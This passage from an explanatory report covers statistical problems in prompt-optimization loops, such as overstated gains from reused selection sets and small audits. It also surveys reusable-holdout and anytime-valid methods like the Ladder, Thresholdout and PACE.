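Other experiments from October 2026 also found smaller gains on held-out questions, but the size of the drop varied. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 percentage points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a run that gained 15.6 points on the selection set but lost 3.2 points on held-out questions. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used only 24 validation tasks, yet the chosen prompt raised the average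 score on 500 held-out tasks from 0.702 to 0.781. That gain was clearly real, though smaller than on the validation tasks.

### Shrinkage and a small audit

Shrinkage worked well within a single round. The reliability h² can be estimated from the loop's own records, which show how much the new prompts' scores vary and how noisy they are. In tests with 16 questions, the best new prompt's measured lead over the round's average was 5.0 pp too high before shrinkage. After shrinkage, the average lead was within 0.6 pp of the true value.

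To predict how much an adopted prompt's gain is overstated, the developer also needs to know how good new prompts usually are. Hu and Tang took this from separate pilot runs. For prompts adopted in the first round on 16 questions, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 pp, and the observed average was 9.1 pp. The averages matched so closely partly because errors in different settings cancelled out. The model predicted 5.9 pp in one setting where the actual overstatement was 1.9 pp, and 7.0 pp in another where it was 12.9 pp.

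Over a whole run, shrinkage removed most of the average bias but left large errors in particular settings. It corrected too much on TREC, because the early gains there were real, and too little on the other tasks. The luck that builds up on a reused set can raise all the new prompts' scores together, so comparing those scores with one another doesn't reveal it.

Hu and Tang audited the search on questions it had not used, scoring only the starting prompt and the prompt in use after 19 rounds. The table shows the typical error of the reported gain, in percentage points, for three sizes of selection set.

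| How the developer estimates the gain | 16 questions | 64 questions | 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-set scores | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Selection-set scores, shrunk | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Audit on 64 questions | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 questions | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

With a selection set of 16 questions, the loop's own scores overstated the gain by 10.8 percentage points on average. The 64-question audit removed this bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The audit required 128 extra answers, compared with about 1,280 for the search itself. In SIREN, Zhang and colleagues also test a frozen shortlist on questions that the search never used.

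But 5.7 pp is nearly as large as the average real gain in these runs, 6.2 pp, so a small audit can expose a greatly inflated claim but can't confirm a modest improvement. Hu and Tang estimate that confirming one would take a few hundred questions. With a selection set of 256 questions, the 64-question audit was less accurate than the biased selection-set scores, because the audit's sampling error was larger than the inflation in those scores.

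### Why stricter rules didn't help

If a loop adopts too many lucky prompts, an obvious remedy is to make adoption harder. Hu and Tang compared the keep-if-better rule with three stricter ones:

- a significance test at the 5% level
- select-then-confirm, which picks the best prompt on half of the selection set and adopts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half
- a gate based on the adoption threshold described earlier, with the usual quality of new prompts estimated from pilot runs.

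Stricter rules helped with isolated decisions on new questions. With 16 questions, keep-if-better lowered true accuracy by 0.47 pp per decision on average, and the pilot-based gate did 0.77 pp better. In complete loops that reused one set of 16 questions, however, the gate finished 2.1 pp below keep-if-better, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to +0.1 pp. Select-then-confirm finished 1.6 pp below keep-if-better, which is within the noise. On TREC, the significance test lost 7.4 pp of real gain with the smaller model and 12.3 pp with the larger one.

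Hu and Tang suggest that the keep-if-better rule is already strict when the incumbent's score was lucky, an effect they call lock-in. Suppose a prompt with a true accuracy of 60% gets 12 of the 16 questions right. A new prompt with a true accuracy of 70% must get at least 13 right to replace it, which happens only about a quarter of the time if the new prompt doesn't share the incumbent's luck. A stricter rule would reject even more real improvements. Chen and Li's rule for updating models relies on the same effect.

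Some of the results fit this explanation. With 16 questions, the gains of prompts that replaced an earlier winner were overstated by 5.2 pp on average, compared with 9.7 pp in the model for fresh questions. In a small test on TREC, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set of 64 questions every round. The loops then adopted 33 prompts over three runs instead of 16, but the real gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 pp. The test covered only one setting, and none of these comparisons isolates lock-in as the cause.

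Lock-in can also preserve a mediocre prompt that scored well early on by luck. It is unclear whether this made the loops' final prompts much worse. In late rounds, about 14% of the new prompts seemed better than the incumbent, by up to 1.8 pp, and the loops adopted almost none of them. But differences that small are within the error of the 600-question test.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

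Theorists had studied adaptive reuse since the mid-2010s, mostly for competitions and scientific data. Their main idea was to limit how much each answer reveals about the test questions.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a rule for publishing competition scores. The organiser compares each new model's score with the best score published so far. If the new score is better by more than a fixed step η, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score. Contestants therefore learn nothing from small fluctuations, and the published score can improve at most about 1/η times. This limits the number of possible histories of the competition, so Blum and Hardt can bound the error across all of them at once.

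"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" proves that, after k submissions on n questions, the best score published by its Ladder algorithm is wrong by at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), with high probability and however contestants use earlier scores. If the organiser instead publishes every score almost exactly, as the competition site Kaggle did, the majority-vote attack can produce an error that grows with √(k/n).

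The guarantee is too weak for a typical prompt search. With 500 questions, 80 submissions and the best choice of step, the theorem limits the error to about 41 percentage points with 95% confidence. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 277,000 questions. If the developer had fixed the 80 prompts in advance, a standard bound would limit the error to 9 points with the same 500 questions. A follow-up paper, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), shows that the number of questions needed also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

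Blum and Hardt also give a practical version without a fixed step, which publishes a new score only if it beats the old one by more than one standard error of the difference. It resisted their attack on a test with 4,000 labels. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, but that contest had little overfitting to prevent.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout for a wider range of questions about data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops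 answering when the budget runs out. Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single data point has much influence on the answers.

The analyst can ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. But the constants in the proof are so large that keeping 80 answers within 5 pp of the truth with 95% confidence requires about 5.4 million holdout items, even if only one question may expose overfitting. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend people to use those settings directly. Thresholdout worked in their experiment with 10,000 holdout data points and much less added noise than the proof requires. The data contained no signal, so no model could truly exceed 50%. An ordinary reused holdout gave a score of over 63%, while Thresholdout stayed close to 50%.

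*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) explains that such bounds are so loose because they have to hold even against an analyst who is trying to overfit. They often do worse than splitting the data and using a fresh piece each time. The paper's alternative, Guess and Check, lets the analyst propose an estimate and a margin of error by any method, then checks them on a holdout. Later margins widen only when a guess fails. This gave far tighter intervals in the paper's experiments, but a developer with a few hundred questions still has to set some aside for the checks.

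### Betting on each change

More recent work tries to control the decision to adopt a prompt, rather than the published score. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) treats each decision as a series of bets. The program compares the new prompt with the current one question by question and ignores questions that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its wealth on the new prompt at each remaining question, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. It adopts the new prompt if the wealth reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, but with four losses it takes 15 wins.

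If the new prompt is no better, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to at most one in 20. The test is called anytime-valid because this limit holds however often the developer checks and whenever they stop.

Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 selection questions. When the models gave partly random answers and no large improvement was available, keep-if-better adopted 13 to 21 changes per run on GSM8K, and at least 72% of them did not improve accuracy on separate questions. With keep-if-better, the smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE adopted less than one change per run and kept accuracy at its starting level. In other runs, Shawn planted a harmful instruction for the search to remove. PACE removed it and made no other changes. Keep-if-better also adopted useless changes, but reached the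 same final accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE here, so the main benefit of betting was that it could stop early.

PACE's guarantee is narrower than it may seem:

- It covers one candidate, not a whole run. If a run tests 100 useless prompts, up to five false adoptions are consistent with it.
- It doesn't cover a prompt that the developer picked as the best of several on the same questions. That raises the error rate here as it does for an ordinary significance test.
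- The questions must be new to the candidate. If earlier results on them shaped the prompt, the bets may no longer be fair. Shawn relies on experiments, not on the theorem, to argue that this does little harm.

The test can also miss real improvements. It adopts a prompt only if wins exceed losses by at least eight, a margin that 16 questions rarely produce. When Shawn planted a milder handicap, PACE gained 14 percentage points and keep-if-better 18. In their pre-registered runs, Hu and Tang didn't find the loss of accuracy that Shawn saw under keep-if-better, so the case for such a strict test is weaker than Shawn's results alone suggest.

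The evidence on strict rules is mixed. *TAME* (2026) reviews several, including SAGE, which adopts a prompt only if it passes an exact test and doesn't fail too many of the questions the current prompt got right. SAGE's developers report higher final scores than keep-if-better in all 20 of their settings, in contrast to Hu and Tang's results. But SAGE's guarantee, like PACE's, covers each decision separately, not the whole run.

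*SGM* (2025) describes a way to limit error across the whole run. Each attempt to confirm a change can use new questions and has its own share of the allowed error. If the shares add up to 5%, the chance of adopting even one useless change is at most 5%. However, this takes many questions. Suppose a developer allows 20 attempts at 0.25% each and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 5 pp. If the difference between two prompts on one question has a variance of 0.1, as in the earlier example, each attempt needs about 530 new questions, or more than 10,000 for the run.
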